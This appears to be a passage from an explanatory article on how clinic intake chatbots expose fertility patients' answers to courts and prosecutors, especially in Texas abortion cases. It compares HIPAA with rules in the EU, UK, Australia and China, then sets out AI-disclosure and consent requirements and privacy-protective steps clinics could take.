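No public case appears to involve a transcript from a clinic's intake chatbot, though court papers that refer to "medical records" might not mention that a chatbot collected them. Investigators already use conversations with consumer chatbots. In October 2025, federal prosecutors cited a man's ChatGPT prompts when they charged him with starting a deadly fire in Los Angeles. HIPAA would not prevent prosecutors from using chatbot conversations the same way in a pregnancy case.

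### A Texan patient and a Californian clinic

Suppose a woman in Texas books a first visit at a fertility clinic in Los Angeles and fills out the clinic's chatbot intake at home. In response to a question about past pregnancies, she types, "One, in 2024. My sister Anna ordered pills and I took them here."

Texas's abortion laws exempt the pregnant woman herself from punishment, but this does not protect her completely. Prosecutors charged Lizelle Gonzalez with murder despite a similar exemption. A sister who helps her get an abortion is in more danger. Under a 2021 Texas law, almost anyone has four years to sue a person who helped with an illegal abortion, and can win at least $10,000. If the woman's partner learned about the abortion, he could sue her sister.

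The clinic bills insurers, so HIPAA covers the chat even though the patient was in Texas when she typed it. But HIPAA would let the clinic disclose the transcript in response to a court order. The 2024 federal rule might not have helped her either, because it protected only lawful care and she told the chatbot she took the pills in Texas.

How easily someone in Texas could obtain her answer depends on where each copy is:

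| Copy | Could a Texas court or police force get it? |
|---|---|
| Her phone | Yes, with a Texas warrant. Californian law has no effect there |
| The clinic's record | Probably not. A Texas subpoena needs a Californian court's help, and Californian law tells both the court and the clinic to refuse |
| The chatbot vendor or model provider | It depends on the company's location. California restricts what its own communications companies may hand over, but a vendor in Texas must obey a Texas court |
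| A summary sent to her doctor in Texas | Yes, with a court order |

Such out-of-state demands do happen. In 2023 the Texas attorney general demanded records about Texan patients from Seattle Children's Hospital for an inquiry into gender-affirming care. The hospital sued, and he withdrew the demand the following year.

The clinic could reduce the risk by having the patient do the chat on its own tablet when she arrives, which leaves no copy on her phone. It could ask her before sending anything to a doctor in Texas. It could also choose a vendor outside the states with bans and require that vendor to report any legal demand before answering it. These steps cost little. An even simpler and more useful one is to have the chatbot ask patients not to name other people or describe how a pregnancy ended, which would keep Anna out of the record.

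A second reason to wait until the patient arrives is that US states generally treat medical care as taking place where the patient is. A chatbot that only takes a history before a visit is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but suggesting diagnoses to a woman in Texas might count as practising medicine there without a licence.

### Other countries

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to health information whoever holds it. A clinic and a consumer app both need a specific legal ground to process it, so the rules for the two differ much less than in the United States. Police access depends on each country's law. In 2022 Poland, which bans most abortions, began recording pregnancies in a national medical database. The government said prosecutors would need a court's permission to see the records, but critics feared investigators would use the database to find women whose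 pregnancies had ended.

Britain has kept most of the GDPR and adds a special rule for fertility treatment. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, staff at a licensed clinic can face up to two years in prison if they disclose that an identifiable person had treatment, unless an exception applies. HIPAA has no equivalent for fertility records. The British rule probably would not cover a chat that a patient completes before seeing her GP about infertility, because the GP is not a licensed fertility clinic. British prosecutors have used digital evidence in abortion cases. In 2023 they relied partly on internet searches against Carla Foster, who had ended a late pregnancy with pills.

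Australian clinics need consent to collect health information, and the Monash IVF decision on tracking pixels shows that the regulator enforces this. The rules on disclosure to police are looser than HIPAA's in one respect, because a clinic may disclose information without a warrant if it reasonably believes the police need it. In practice, fertility patients have less to fear because abortion is legal, within limits, in every state.

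China requires separate consent for sensitive information, including medical data. Its authorities have broad powers to obtain such data for their official duties, and patients have few ways to challenge them. Personal questions about marriage, rather than abortion, may have the most immediate consequences there, because Chinese clinics generally offer IVF only to married couples.

### Telling patients and asking for consent

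HIPAA lets a clinic use patients' information for treatment without their consent. Many American patients believe that they consent to the use of their data when they sign a clinic's HIPAA form, but the signature only confirms that they received a privacy notice. The November 2026 rule looks set to end the signature as well, according to *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026) by NCPA, a pharmacists' association. Patients will lose little, since few people read the notice before signing. But clinics with a chatbot will need to find another time to explain what happens to patients' answers.

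Consumer apps may not have to tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data. In August 2026 a Senate committee approved a health privacy bill after removing a provision that would have required this, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by the software company Sahha.

No general federal law requires a clinic to tell patients that they are talking to AI, but some states do. Since 2025, California has required a notice and instructions for reaching a person when generative AI communicates with patients about their health. The notice must stay visible throughout a live chat. No notice is needed if a licensed professional reviews the message first, but nobody does that in an ordinary intake chat. A chatbot that only asks questions might fall outside the law, but one that discusses possible diagnoses would not. Texas has required healthcare providers to disclose their use of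 AI in treatment since January 2026.

Since August 2026, people in the EU have had a right to know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. China has required visible labels on AI-generated text, including in chatbots, since September 2025. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. This rule would probably cover an intake chatbot that ranks patients by urgency.

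Clinics may soon know less about their AI tools. HHS has proposed dropping a requirement that developers of certified health software publish a "model card", a short account of how an AI feature works and where it is unreliable. Fenwick advises providers to strengthen their own checks in response.

These laws require a clinic to disclose that the chatbot is AI, but a fertility patient may care more about who will read her answers. In a useful notice, the clinic would tell her, before the first question, whether it keeps the full conversation, which companies store it and whether her doctor at home will get a copy. The clinic would also tell her that a court can order it to hand over the conversation, and that she can leave any question for the doctor. She should be able to refuse the chat and still keep her appointment, because her consent means little if she would lose the appointment by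 refusing.
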